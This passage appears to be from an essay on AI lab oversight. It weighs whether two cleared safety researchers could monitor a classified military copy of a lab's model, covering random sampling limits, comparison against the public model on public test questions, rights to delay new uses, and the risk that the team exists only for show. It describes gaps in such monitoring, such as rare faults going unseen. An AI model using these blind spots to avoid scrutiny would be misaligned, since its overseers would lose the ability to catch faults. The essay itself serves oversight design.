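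Two safety researchers working inside a classified project could find common faults in the model's answers, but they would seldom see rare ones. If 5,000 analysts each make 20 requests a day, the classified copy of the model answers 100,000 requests. If the researchers each read 200 of those answers a day, chosen at random, they would see 0.4% of them. They would find a fault that affects one answer in 100 about four times a day. A fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would occur about once a day, but they would see it only about once every 250 working days. Automatic monitoring could direct them to suspicious answers, though it might miss the kinds of fault that nobody had thought to look for.

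Reporting what they found would be harder. They could tell the cleared manager and the Pentagon, but in a team of two they couldn't complain anonymously, because everyone would know one of them had done it. They might also face pressure from a customer that sees some safeguards as a nuisance. If they objected to a demand like the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle uncovered, they would have few colleagues nearby to support them.

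Comparing the classified copy with the public model is more promising, as long as the test questions are public. Suppose the two researchers put the same 500 questions to both, and the public model fails 20 while the classified copy fails 45. Luck would very rarely produce a gap that large. If they used only 100 questions, and the public model failed four while the classified copy failed nine, luck would produce a gap at least that big about one time in seven. Marking 1,000 answers at three minutes each takes 50 hours, so even a tiny team could repeat the larger test after every update.

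The open team would then know that something had gone wrong with the classified copy, and might be able to reproduce the fault. But the Pentagon could classify the scores, so before signing, Brackley would need it to agree that scores on public questions are unclassified. Tests that use real intelligence reports would have to stay inside the classified work, although the cleared pair could ask for permission to write invented examples with similar features, much as Anthropic and the NNSA did for the nuclear classifier.

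The team would find it hard to stop the military from using a model it already has. If the team refused to approve an update, the military would keep using the old version, which might be the one with the fault. The lab can switch the model off only if it runs the model itself, as OpenAI says it does, and commanders have good reason to reject a supplier that might do this during an operation. Delaying a new use is much more realistic. According to Barak, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would begin with the least risky and most familiar kinds of work and expand gradually. The team could have the right to delay each expansion until the model passed a test.

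The threshold that Khlaaf and West demand would make this right more useful. Brackley and the Pentagon could publish in advance the error rate that the model must achieve before analysts use it for, say, reports about possible targets, while keeping the test and its results secret. The public would at least know the standard and could argue about it. The cleared researchers would have a written rule to point to when a general or a sales manager wanted to go ahead. The Pentagon already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the idea wouldn't be entirely new to it. But it could still refuse to give a supplier's employees a veto and buy from someone else.

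Sceptics would say the arrangement is for show. Brackley could tell the public that safety researchers oversee its military work, while the two researchers would have little power and would share the blame if something went wrong. This is a real danger because a lab can advertise a cleared team without giving it anything to do. Publishing the size of the team would help a little. If Brackley reported two cleared safety researchers in March and none in September, outsiders would know to ask what had happened, even if neither researcher could explain why they had left.

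A small cleared team is therefore worth having if the lab has already decided to supply the military and the contract makes testing part of the researchers' job, allows them to release scores on public questions, and lets them hold up new uses that fail their tests. The team could then catch faults that nobody else at the lab would see, while most of its colleagues remained free to publish. Without these terms, the two researchers would mainly provide reassurance, and they would do better to stay with the other 28 and say plainly that none of the full team's results apply to the classified copy.
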